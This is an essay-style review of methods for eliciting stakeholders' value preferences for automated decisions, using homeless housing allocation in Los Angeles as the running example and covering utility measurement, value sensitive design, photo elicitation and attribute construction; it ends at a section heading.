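# Eliciting Stakeholders' Value Preferences for Automated Decisions

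## What preference elicitation is and why automated decisions need it

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want, and how much they want it, so that somebody or something else can decide on their behalf. Researchers in marketing, operations research and artificial intelligence have built methods for it, and doctors do it informally when they ask a patient how much risk of side effects she would accept for less pain. Automated decisions need a more explicit version, because a program that ranks options must be given some rule for trading one goal against another.

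In January 2024 the Los Angeles area had more than 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 permanent housing units for them, most already occupied, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025). For years the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which coordinated the response, had ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that turned answers about housing history, health and daily life into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Its creators never meant it for matching people to homes, and White applicants tended to score higher than others. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative, a program that uses past records to estimate how likely each person is to leave homelessness with permanent supportive housing (an affordable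 home with health care and other help attached), with short-term rent assistance, or with services alone. The program then assigns people to three queues so that as many as possible leave homelessness with the available housing.

The program can also enforce a fairness rule, but the historical records give little help in choosing one. One version of the program equalised the share of each racial group that gets permanent supportive housing (allocation parity), and another equalised the share that leaves homelessness (outcome parity). Black residents already received this housing at rates equal to or higher than other groups, yet they returned to homelessness far more often. Giving each group the same share of housing therefore leaves outcomes unequal, and equalising outcomes would almost certainly mean housing a larger share of some groups than others. On the historical data, each version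 would have moved about 300 more people out of homelessness than the actual practice did, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Johnston and colleagues showed both versions to 13 people who shape housing policy in the city, and the participants disagreed about which they preferred. One distrusted outcome parity because the program learns from a past in which Latino and Asian residents may have received little, and "felt better" about allocation parity. Another objected that "not every person needs permanent supportive housing", which makes equal shares of it an odd target. Better records might ease the worry about history, but people would still have to decide which kind of equality they want.

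The institutions have since changed. Schrank (2026), in *LA County to take over homeless count from LA Homeless Services Authority*, reported a vote to transfer significant control of the homelessness response to county officials, and a 19-item form has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to the 2026 notice *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. The trade-off remains, and other cities face it too. San Francisco's Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing (HSH, 2026) describes a scored interview that combines the chronicity of a household's homelessness, its vulnerability and its barriers to housing. Whoever sets the points decides how much each factor counts relative to the others, whether or not they mean to.

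### Why the designers cannot fill in the weights

Earlier housing tools came close to letting engineers simply choose sensible weights. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that these tools assumed policymakers' preferences were perfectly known, while officials at LAHSA privately described working out those preferences as a recurring challenge.

Even choosing a measure of fairness involves a value judgement. Mashiat and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, examined records from a regional homeless system to see whether its assignments favoured households with children or those without. The answer depended on whether they measured how much a household gained from its service or how far it fell short of the best service it could have had. An engineer who picks one of those measures is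 making a social policy decision, probably without noticing. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found, more generally, that developers who reduce a goal to a formula often fail to capture what people want.

The designers also cannot infer the weights from past decisions. Los Angeles never had enough housing to follow its scoring policy, and caseworkers sometimes disregarded the score because they thought it misjudged a client. One official told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician called about a particular client, staff had to comply regardless of the score. If a program learned its weights from those decisions, the weights would reflect the housing shortage and political pressure as well as values.

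### Terms

A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses a system or is affected by its decisions. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that controls how a phone rings. The caller and the person who answers are stakeholders, and so is the library that wants its reading room quiet. In Los Angeles, the applicants are stakeholders although they never use the matching software. Two of the 13 policymakers interviewed had been homeless.

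A *value* is something a person considers important in life, such as safety, independence or fairness. A *value preference* is how important a person considers one value relative to another in a given context. Murukannaiah and colleagues imagine Charlie, who is visually impaired and ranks safety above privacy when he travels, so his phone photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When he travels with a friend he trusts, he doesn't need to give up his privacy. A system that stored "Charlie prefers safety to privacy" without the context would therefore serve him badly.

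Values are too abstract to compute with, so elicitation methods use *attributes*, which are measurable features of an outcome, such as waiting time or cost. An *outcome* is a complete result of a decision, with a level on every attribute. Vayanos and colleagues describe a housing policy by 17 attributes. One is efficiency, the number of people expected to still be housed after a year under the policy. Two measure how complicated the rule is, since officials want to be able to read it. The other 14 concern fairness: the average result for each of ten groups defined by race, age or gender; the result for the worst-off group in each of those three categories; and the number of protected characteristics the rule directly depends on.

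A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number so that choices with higher expected numbers are preferred. A choice's expected number is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Usage in the literature is looser, and McKinlay and colleagues found authors treating values, goals and preferences as interchangeable.

### Putting a number on an outcome

A *query* is a single question to a person about their preferences. The classic query for measuring utility is the *standard gamble*. Suppose a housing applicant faces four possible outcomes. For her, the best is a permanent apartment next month and the worst is a shelter bed with nothing to follow. A year's rent subsidy and a permanent apartment in three years fall in between. The interviewer assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then asks her to choose between the rent subsidy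 for certain and a gamble that gives her the apartment next month with probability *p* and the shelter bed otherwise.

She takes the gamble at *p* = 0.95 but keeps the subsidy at *p* = 0.5. The interviewer adjusts *p* until she finds the two equally good, at *p* = 0.7. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the subsidy must also have a utility of 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives a utility of 0.3 for the apartment in three years.

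We can now use these numbers to predict choices that nobody asked her about. Programme A guarantees the subsidy, which is worth 0.7. Programme B gives her an even chance of an apartment next month or in three years, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so she should prefer A.

The interviewer chose 0 and 1, but any two numbers would work as long as the better outcome got the higher one. If every utility is multiplied by 100 and increased by 20, Programme A scores 90 and Programme B scores 85, so A still ranks higher. In general, if *v* = *a* × *u* + *b* with *a* greater than zero, the expected value of *v* is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in the size of a degree and the position of zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles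 meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some such function, and that only the function's scale and zero point can be chosen freely.

Other transformations of the utilities can change the recommendation. Squaring the four utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, at 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1, but Programme A now scores 0.49 and Programme B 0.545, so the recommendation switches from A to B. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough when results are uncertain, because the sizes of the gaps matter. The scale's zero and unit are also arbitrary, so nobody can say that one outcome is "twice as good" as another, since moving the zero changes the ratio. And if two applicants both give the subsidy 0.7, this does not show that it would do them equal good, because each has placed it between her own best and worst outcomes.

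### Too many outcomes and too few reliable numbers

With four outcomes, the interviewer needs two gambles. But the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes, since *n* attributes with *k* levels each give *k* to the power *n* outcomes. If each of the 17 housing attributes had just three levels, there would be 129,140,163 outcomes. At a minute per gamble, the interview would last about 245 years, and an eighteenth attribute would triple that. Vayanos and colleagues say preference surveys usually have around ten questions, beyond which people tire.

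Practical methods get from millions to ten by assuming some structure. The simplest assumption is an *additive model*, in which utility is a sum of one term per attribute. A generalized additive independence (GAI) model relaxes this by summing over small groups of attributes, which may overlap. An agency with a dozen candidate policies also needs to know only which of them to adopt, so it can skip questions whose answers could not change that choice. Some methods can recommend an option while much of the utility function is still unknown, for instance by minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss of utility relative to the best alternative.

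The other difficulty is that people are poor at stating numbers. McKinlay and colleagues report in their review that people lack skill at stating preferences explicitly or quantifying them, and struggle to compare enough scenarios in their heads to cover every eventuality. If the applicant had settled on 0.64 instead of 0.7, Programme B would have won, and few people know their preferences to within six percentage points on a gamble they have never faced.

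Officials have the same trouble. Those Vayanos and colleagues spoke to could choose between two policies but found it very hard to state a full preference profile. That is a reason to ask for comparisons, although each answer carries far less information than a number would. Ten two-way choices can produce at most 1,024 different patterns of response.

Murukannaiah and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think it is "likely to be futile" to ask people directly which values they prefer, because in one study answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what participants did in real life. They would have software learn from people's behavior instead. The study is a good reason to be wary of hypothetical dilemmas, but it may not justify giving up on all direct questions. Learning from behavior also requires a record of relevant choices. As Vayanos and colleagues point out, high-stakes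 fields such as housing often have no such record, so someone has to ask people what they prefer.

### Two traditions

Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists who surveyed the field in *Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (2008), represent the quantitative tradition. They take the attributes and available options as known and estimate the user's utility function. The system starts with uncertain parameters and narrows the uncertainty by asking the user a series of questions. It chooses questions for what they can contribute to the decision, and it can stop well before it knows the whole function. This approach defines exactly what each answer implies and produces a recommendation, but it offers little to a person whose concern is missing from the list of attributes.

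In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche take up the earlier question of which values are present at all. They were responding to value sensitive design (VSD), a method begun by Batya Friedman and colleagues for taking account of human values when designing technology. They argued that a researcher who arrives with a ready-made classification of values may miss what people in a particular place care about. They therefore began with fieldwork, using photographs to prompt people to talk about their lives (photo elicitation). Such work yields people's own accounts of what matters to them, usually from a small number of participants, but it does not produce utilities.

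In the housing case, either tradition alone would miss something. Several officials interviewed by Johnston and colleagues mentioned the applicant's own wishes, since an applicant can decline a home, and one added that older units may be in poorly resourced areas. None of the 17 attributes records whether people wanted the homes they got or where those homes were, so even a perfect estimate of an official's utility over the 17 would leave out both. Understanding in detail why applicants refuse homes would not, by itself, be enough for a program to choose a policy.

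### Identification, estimation, aggregation

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a framework that covers both, with three steps. *Identification* finds the values relevant to a context, *estimation* finds how each stakeholder prioritises them, and *aggregation* combines the individual priorities into one basis for decision. The work of Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche is mainly identification, and that of Braziunas and Boutilier is mainly estimation. Surveys also estimate priorities, though over a predetermined list of values. VSD researchers have also used their photographs in estimation, to tie people's answers to a real setting.

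The two approaches don't fit together perfectly, because Liscio and colleagues mostly have in mind a ranking of values, such as fairness above speed, whereas Braziunas and Boutilier estimate utilities of outcomes. You can't tell from a ranking how many extra months of waiting a given gain in fairness is worth. Somebody has to translate the identified values into attributes before anyone can make numerical estimates.

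Each step depends on the one before it. Nobody can estimate the weight of a value that is not on the list, or aggregate priorities that nobody has estimated. An error in an early step can therefore cause a surprising result later. Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. The software's estimate of her values differs noticeably from its estimate of society's. The list of values may be missing something she cares about, in which case identification has to be revisited. The software may have misinterpreted her behaviour, which is a fault in estimation. Or Amber may dispute that she differs from society, which calls the aggregation into question. In their proposal, a software agent would go through these possibilities with her, and stakeholders would have a say in any correction.

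The official's remark that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the official gives allocation parity a low weight, or that the official cares about a value neither parity rule measures, the fit between a person and a home. Until someone asks which, it is too early to treat the split among the 13 as a disagreement that aggregation should resolve.

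## Finding out which values matter to the people affected

A team first has to decide whom to ask about values, and including only the people who will use the system is usually too narrow. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are all the other people affected by its use. In the paper's example, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but thought too little about patients, who never use the software but whose privacy is at risk.

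The same distinction applies to housing software. The direct stakeholders are the caseworkers who enter applicants' histories, the staff who make the matches, and the officials who read the results. Applicants, like patients, are indirect stakeholders, as are the children who would move with them, the relatives they would leave behind, and the landlords and neighbours.

A team can find the affected groups by tracing the information and asking who supplies it, who enters it, who reads the result, who acts on it, whose life then changes, and who goes without because somebody else was chosen. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the team then list the benefits and harms for each group. They point out that one person can belong to several groups, like a city planner who uses a planning tool at work and lives in the city it covers. They also warn against confusing direct use with power, since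 an assembly line worker may use a system all day and have no say in it.

Some designs affect nearly everyone, so the list of indirect stakeholders has no obvious limit. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. If members of a group can't easily speak for themselves, as with young children, an advocate can represent them. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds that designers should be able to justify which groups they include and leave out. It mentions a phone app for bus passengers, for which this kind of analysis identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders.

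*About VSD*, a web page on the method, also lists "excluded" stakeholders. In Los Angeles these would include people who sleep outside and have never filled in an assessment form. Le Dantec and Edwards (2008) observe in *Designs on Dignity* that people who live outside the support system are the hardest to get information about. So a team that recruits only through shelters will miss them.

### How value sensitive design works

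VSD combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and how to define each one. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In a technical investigation, they study or build the technology to see which values its features support or hinder.

Friedman and her collaborators studied how web browsers handled cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. They started from the value of informed consent and used the literature on research ethics to divide it into five conditions: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked successive versions of two popular browsers against those conditions. As late as 1999, both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm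 a cookie might do.

The team next modified a third browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Evaluations during this work led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, to their definition of the value. They added it because people who face constant requests for consent either stop paying attention to them or start answering by rote.

Friedman and colleagues also supply a list of values that often come up in system design. The version that Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche criticised has twelve entries: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. Some versions add courtesy. Designers first write down the benefits and harms, then use the list to identify the corresponding values. An invasion of privacy obviously corresponds to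 privacy, but an office worker's improved mood is harder to place because it might bear on psychological welfare, creativity, productivity or health.

### Three complaints about the method

A housing project illustrates Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche's objection to ready-made classifications of values. The team goes down the list and finds privacy, because applicants disclose their medical histories, then freedom from bias, because of the racial gap in scores, then accountability. These concerns are real, but a table that looks adequate gives the team little reason to keep looking, and it still hasn't learned that one applicant is terrified of losing touch with her mother.

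They also complained that VSD offers too little guidance on how to do the empirical work. Friedman and colleagues say that any social science method could apply, from interviews to physiological measurements, which is true but doesn't help an engineer choose one. Poole, Le Dantec and colleagues, in *Reflecting on the Invisible*, had noticed the same gap but saw it more positively, as an invitation to borrow techniques from sociology and public policy.

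The remaining complaint was that a team following the practical advice in VSD can identify stakeholders, list harms, match them to values, read the philosophical literature on each value and look for conflicts, all before speaking to any stakeholders. By then it has decided what to ask about. Friedman would answer that the investigations are iterative, and the cookie project's team did revise its definition of informed consent. But the team was evaluating a browser it had built around informed consent, so the evaluations were unlikely to reveal that users cared more about something else.

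Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche wanted to reform VSD rather than abandon it. They proposed putting fieldwork first and letting participants lead it, so that the working list of values would come from what people showed and said. Their approach was close to participatory design, a tradition in which the people who will use a system, originally workers and their unions, help to design it. Both try to reduce the researcher's power over the participant. But the participants in their studies did not design anything. They chose what to photograph or talk about, and the researchers decided afterwards which values the material contained. An agency that wants stakeholders to have a say in the decision itself will need to do more.

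### What the photographs brought out

The case for the reform rests on three photo-elicitation studies. In the homelessness study, the participants took the photographs. Le Dantec and Edwards recruited 28 people through two outreach centres in a large American city and gave each a disposable camera. The instructions on its case were to photograph places where the person had needed help, things they used, such as telephones and buses, and their daily activities. The researchers deliberately kept the word "technology" off the camera. They collected the cameras after two weeks and held interviews a week later.

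Thirteen people finished the study, eleven men and two women, all between 46 and 55. They had spent an average of three years on the street, but all had a place in a shelter or transitional housing by the time of the study. They talked repeatedly about staying connected to family and friends. One said the biggest danger for homeless people was getting disconnected, and compared it to disappearing from the face of the earth. Another had lost contact with his mother when Hurricane Katrina scattered his family in 2005. The Red Cross traced her, but when he called he heard only a recording of her voice.

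Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche drew a second value from this study, control over one's identity. The man from New Orleans had complained of having to replace his home address with a homeless shelter's. Anyone he gives that address to can learn that he lives in a shelter, which he might prefer to keep private.

Le Dantec and Edwards cite earlier interviews by the researcher Julia Hersberger, whose homeless participants felt they already had too much information because service providers kept giving it to them. A designer without such fieldwork might well have assumed that homeless people lack information and built them a directory of services.

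Poole and colleagues studied people's views of radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which are chips with antennas that a nearby reader can identify by radio. Transport cards, passports and pets carry them, usually out of sight. The researchers interviewed 25 people in the United States and 10 in Britain, aged 18 to 71. They chose 72 photographs and asked participants to sort them by whether each had anything to do with RFID, and to explain why. Over two-thirds had used the technology, but only a fifth knew they had. Many said at first that they had no opinion of it, but expressed many opinions when they looked at the photographs.

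Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche identified justice, being knowledgeable and being normal as values in these interviews. Participants called implanted tags repulsive, but most didn't object to forcing them on dangerous criminals, who they felt deserved to lose their freedom. Participants seem to have raised the subject of criminals themselves, since the picture categories that Poole and colleagues list include pets, passports and weather but no police or prisons. Several said that only paranoid or interfering people worried about RFID, then listed worries of their own. One had never asked about it because they believed people shouldn't talk about things they don't understand.

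None of the 35 participants felt able to challenge how organisations use the tags. This should concern any agency that treats a lack of complaints as acceptance. Privacy, the focus of most earlier research, was one of many concerns participants raised.

In the third study, Susan Wyche and her colleagues used historical pictures to talk with older people about housework. *Historical analysis as a design tool* (Nova, 2008) reports that these elders described difficult but enjoyable work that technology had since removed. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche identified the values as a work ethic, durability and togetherness. Designers of household technology usually make ease of use their guiding principle, but if a family talked while washing the dishes, a dishwasher also removes that time together.

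### Who should take the pictures

Having participants take the photographs is a good choice when the researchers don't know the setting well or have much more power than the people they are interviewing. Le Dantec and Edwards chose the technique because it gives participants more control of the interview and helps them look afresh at everyday things.

The technique is slow, though, and people drop out. One of the two centres let clients ask for help only once every 90 days. Of the 14 cameras handed out there, one came back, a week late and with no contact details. The other centre served lunch and ran recovery meetings every day, and 13 of its 14 participants completed the study. So the technique works best where people have other reasons to return. If participants used their own phones, they would have no camera to return, but researchers would still need to get them back for an interview.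 Researchers would also have to take care with pictures that record locations and other people's faces.

Researchers should choose the pictures when the subject is invisible, unfamiliar, unbuilt or in the past. Matching software, like RFID, is invisible, and an applicant cannot photograph a score. This approach also needs only one meeting, which took 30 to 90 minutes in the RFID study, and everyone responds to the same material. A team could show applicants an assessment form, a crowded waiting room, a letter offering a home, a bus stop at the far edge of the city and a building with no lift. It should add some pictures that look irrelevant, because participants could otherwise guess what the researchers expect to hear. Poole and colleagues included weather and nature scenes, and told participants that some photographs might have no connection with the subject.

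A housing agency could do both by asking one group of applicants to take photographs and, with their permission, showing those photographs to a second group. The applicants' photographs would make a better set than any the team would think of by itself.

### What to ask

People who depend on an agency may feel unable to refuse its researchers. Le Dantec and Edwards asked staff to introduce them, had caseworkers check that a $20 gift or transport card would not put pressure on anyone, and stressed that taking part was unrelated to receiving services. They collected no contact details or demographic data until the last meeting, so that people could quietly drop out. In a housing study, researchers must also be able to promise that nothing an applicant says will affect her place in the queue, and the agency must keep that promise.

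The participant starts the interview by going through the photographs at her own pace. Follow-up questions are about the picture: what was happening, who else was there, and what would change if the thing pictured were gone. It is also worth asking why she did not photograph a particular thing, which was one of the questions in the homelessness study.

After choosing the pictures, researchers should first ask what the participant already knows about the subject and listen to the words she uses. If a participant in the RFID study talked about "chips", the interviewer used that word too. Interviewers also encouraged people to say whatever came to mind about each picture, even if it seemed silly or wrong. Poole and colleagues preferred these interviews to questionnaires, which cover only the issues their designers already know about, may use terms that people don't understand, and can contain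 hints that people learn from.

Direct questions about values should come last, since the question itself names the value. Interviewers can use wording from VSD researchers and ask whether it is all right or not all right for the system to do a certain thing, and why. To ask about conflicts, the interviewer can describe two people who disagree, give each person's reasons, and ask whose view is closer to the participant's own, because it is easier to side with somebody than to volunteer an unpopular opinion. For example, an applicant might hear that some people would take any apartment to get indoors this month, while others would stay in a shelter longer to live near their family.

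### Drawing up the local list

Workshops and the analysis of existing texts can also produce a list of values. With interviews, the work goes roughly as follows.

1. Two people separately mark every passage in which a participant protects something, misses it or objects to losing it. Then they compare and argue about the differences.
2. They group the passages and name each group in the participants' own words, so "staying connected" stays as it is and does not become "social welfare". Each value gets a one-sentence definition and up to three quotations. VSD researchers use the same format in their coding manuals, which can run long: the one for a study of cameras in a public square has 36 pages.
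3. For each value they record who raised it and in answer to what. A value that appears only after a direct question deserves less confidence than one that several people brought up themselves.
4. They show the list to participants, and to some people they did not interview, and ask what is missing or badly named.
5. Only then do they open the general list. If it contains a value with no local counterpart, they ask stakeholders whether it matters here, and if it does they add it with a note of where it came from.

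The last step matters more than Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche's criticism might suggest. Applicants who have handed over their medical histories at every office for years may never mention privacy, because they no longer expect any. The RFID participants had concerns but thought they could not act on them, which shows how easily this could happen. A general list is a fair way to check for values that people have stopped mentioning, as long as it comes after the fieldwork.

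The team should also write down its own values. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues recommend distinguishing the designers' personal values, the values the project has officially committed to, and the stakeholders' values. In one of their examples, the designers of a computer simulation for planning land use and transport leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to hold itself to that promise.

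### The reply from VSD

Alan Borning, a co-author of the original account of VSD, has accepted some of the criticism. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Michael Muller (2012) wrote that VSD "overclaims in a number of key respects" and that this had discouraged people from using it. They recommended toning down its position on universal values and putting lists of values in context. They also wanted published studies to give more room to participants' voices and to make clear when the researchers were speaking for themselves.

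The complaint about tools has a fuller answer than the complaint about the order of work. The 2017 survey describes 14 methods, including interviews, sketches, scenarios and long-term ethnographic study. In one project it cites, homeless young people wrote their own scenarios about mobile phones and safety, which is participant-led fieldwork. As for the order of work, Friedman and colleagues had always said that a project can start from a value, a technology or a context of use. That allows early fieldwork but doesn't require it, and a team in a hurry will probably start with whatever it can do at a desk.

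The disagreement about universal values is partly about how abstractly to describe them. Friedman and colleagues hold that certain values, though not all, exist in every culture but take different forms. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo maintain some kinds of privacy by convention, without separate rooms. They say a value looks more universal when it is described more abstractly. By that reasoning, most of the fieldwork values fit on the general list. Staying connected counts as human welfare, and durability might count as environmental sustainability.

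But general terms leave out details that a designer needs. An agency could improve "human welfare" with an on-site clinic and still leave every resident two hours from the nearest relative. A woman who wants a mixer to last forty years may be thinking of thrift, or of pride in looking after things, rather than the environment. General terms are useful for comparing projects and noticing omissions, but local terms are better for deciding what a program should take into account.

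It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a value. The original account included morning tea and a walk in the woods, while the 2017 survey's working definition emphasizes ethical and moral concerns. The broader definition is safer for elicitation. If an applicant turns down an apartment because she can't bring her dog, a program that ignores her attachment to the dog will keep making offers she refuses, whether or not that attachment is a moral value.

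### Does talk about values reveal values?

Discursive psychologists doubt what everything so far has assumed, that people have values and a good interview brings them out. They study what people do with talk, such as justifying themselves, assigning blame or making an impression, and don't treat answers as reports of what is in the speaker's head. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) applies this approach to interviews with designers about the values in their work. Many designers tried to justify their values by explaining where those values came from, but had difficulty describing how they influenced any decision. The paper suggests that the designers were managing how they appeared to the interviewer rather than disclosing an underlying mental state.

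Photo elicitation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't begin by asking people to name their values. A man describing how he tried to telephone his mother is recounting something he did. But he is still talking to a researcher, and impression management occurs throughout the RFID interviews. When participants insisted that only paranoid people worry about tags, they may have been revealing that they value being normal, or they may equally have been trying to seem normal to the interviewer. Which of these is true can't be determined from the transcripts alone, and a designer would expect the concern to affect what people do outside the interview only if they do value being normal.

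The objection is less serious for listing people's values than for measuring their strength. People justifying themselves to an interviewer will give reasons they expect others to accept, and a public agency needs to know those reasons. The list will be weakest on things people are ashamed of wanting. When the aim is to measure how strongly people hold a value, the gap between what they say and what they choose becomes a separate problem.

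### Small samples and the interpreter's hand

Suppose one applicant in ten cares deeply about some value, and anyone who does will mention it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen interviewees all fail to raise it is 0.9 to the power *n*. That is about 25 percent for 13 interviews, the number in the homelessness study, and about 2.5 percent for 35, the number in the RFID study. If only half of the people who hold the value mention it, the chance of missing it in 13 interviews rises to just over 50 percent.

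Those figures make the studies look better than they are, because neither sample was random. Poole and colleagues recruited by word of mouth and at a festival. In the homelessness study, everyone who finished came from the centre that dealt with addiction, mental illness and disability. The other centre helped the working poor with food, rent and utility bills, and its clients were as likely to be women, often with children, as single men. None of them completed an interview. The researchers had the impression that the people who dropped out were more often women, and several of those who dropped out had said they were looking for work. A working mother of two may care most about something that would never come up in 13 interviews focused mostly on life on the street, and interviewing another 50 people at the same centre would not fix that.

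The researchers' own interests also shape the results. The most striking finding of the homelessness study is about staying connected, and the quotations leave little doubt that this mattered to the people quoted. But Le Dantec and Edwards asked every participant how they kept in touch with friends and family, and they began their analysis from the themes that had motivated the interviews, one of which was social networks. New themes did emerge as they went along, but a team that had asked everyone about food or sleep would probably have reported a different main finding. This is a reason to record which question prompted each answer, and to have someone outside the team read a few of the transcripts.

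The interviews also don't show how much weight people give each value. The number of people who mentioned a value is an unreliable measure of its importance, because it depends on what the interviewer asked and on how easily people talk about the subject.

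## Turning values into measurable attributes and real options

A value on a local list, such as independence, is still too vague for a program to use. McKinlay and colleagues complain that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, leaving developers to decide what the words mean in practice. Decision analysts, who study choices with several competing goals, turn a value into an *objective* before assigning numbers. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes an objective as something a decision maker wants to achieve by making the decision. For a summer holiday, the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, be active outdoors and keep costs under control.

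Franco and Montibeller (2011) note that researchers have written far more about the mathematics of such decisions than about this early work of defining objectives, attributes and options.

### From a remark to a number

Suppose a housing applicant with a bad hip says of her last apartment, "I had to ring my nephew every time I needed milk." The interviewer asks what bothered her about that, and she says she hates having to ask. The team records the value as independence and keeps "not having to ask" as her wording. It then adds a direction and a setting to form the objective that tenants should be able to do as much as possible for themselves from their new home.

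For the attribute, the team lists five trips that most tenants make regularly (to a food shop, a clinic, a pharmacy, a launderette and a bus stop) and counts how many the applicant could make without help. Her old apartment, on the third floor with no lift, scores 0. A ground-floor apartment near everything except the clinic scores 4. Staff can work out the score in advance from the address, the building and what she tells them about walking. The program has to compare homes before she moves, so it can't use a survey that asks tenants after a year how independent they feel, although that would be closer to the value.

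The team should then check the attribute with the stakeholder. They might ask her to compare a home that scores 4 but has a curfew and bans visitors with one that scores 3 and has no such rules. If she says the second would give her more independence, the count has missed part of what she meant, and the team should add a separate attribute for the building's rules.

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. Rent in dollars is a natural attribute because everyone already uses it. The count of trips is constructed for this decision. Whether the building has a lift would be a proxy, since it is linked to what the applicant wants but doesn't measure it directly. Proxies are easy to collect, but they can miss what the applicant wants, for example when a building has a lift but is two miles from the nearest shop.

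The same paper lists five desirable properties: an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A box marked "suitable for independent living" is ambiguous because two caseworkers could tick it for different reasons. The lift is not a direct attribute. A statistician might accept an accessibility index of 0.62, but an applicant could not say what she would give up to raise it to 0.7.

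### Testing the whole set

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* is the standard account of the method, also give criteria for the whole set of attributes. The set should be complete but small enough to reason about, every attribute should be measurable in practice, and no consideration should be counted twice. People should also be able to assess the attributes a few at a time.

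People forget their own objectives, so it is difficult to list them all. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010) attributes this to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, and not thinking deeply enough to spell out every objective within the range they do consider. It reports experiments with several prompts, including sample objectives, categories and direct challenges to do better. A team can also describe two homes that score the same on every attribute and ask an applicant whether she would mind which one she got, since a preference would mean the list is missing something she cares about.

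Double counting can change a decision without anyone noticing. Suppose an applicant gives independence a weight of 0.4 and closeness to family 0.6, and the agency scores each home from 0 to 1 on both. Home A scores 0.9 on independence and 0.4 on closeness, for a total of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64, so B wins. The agency then adds "accessibility", which measures much the same thing as independence, with a weight of 0.4. If each home gets the same score for accessibility as it did for independence, Home A rises to 0.96 and Home B to 0.80, so A wins. Independence, counted twice, now has 57 percent of the total weight, although the applicant's wishes haven't changed.

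A complete set of attributes tends to be long. The safest attributes to drop are those on which the available options barely differ, because they can't affect the choice. The team should keep a note of them in case a new option differs on one.

### Ends and means

The applicant may say that she wants a lift. When the interviewer asks why, she says it would let her go out alone. When the interviewer asks why that matters, she says she hates having to ask people for things. If she can give no further reason, then not having to ask is an *end*, something she wants for its own sake in this decision. The lift is a *means* to that end.

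If the agency asks her to weight the lift, her answer will combine how much she wants independence with how much she thinks a lift would help. How much it would help is a factual question, and the building's manager may know that the lift breaks down every month. Two applicants who care equally about independence could weight the lift very differently because only one has heard about the breakdowns. If the list also includes independence, the agency will count it twice.

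Something like this seems to have happened at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) asked people to weight objectives for the campus's future energy supply, including energy diversity, meaning a supply spread over different sources. One stakeholder gave diversity a weight of zero, saying that more kinds of technology would require more staff. Another gave it a low weight, saying that diversity isn't enough without a variety of suppliers. Bergup and colleagues treat diversity as an objective in its own right, but both remarks are about its consequences. Staffing was already a separate attribute, so the first stakeholder was probably counting staffing twice, and the zero is weak evidence of how much that person cares about a secure supply.

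The same confusion is likely when people discuss AI systems. In a study of language models used in research, *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) found that the values people wanted from the model, such as transparency and efficiency, were often means to human values such as integrity and care. Asking users to weight transparency against integrity would then make them compare a means with the end it serves.

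Sometimes people can measure only the means to an end. The question put to stakeholders should then state its consequence, for example that a lift in this building would let the applicant make four of her five trips alone.

### Finding values in thousands of comments

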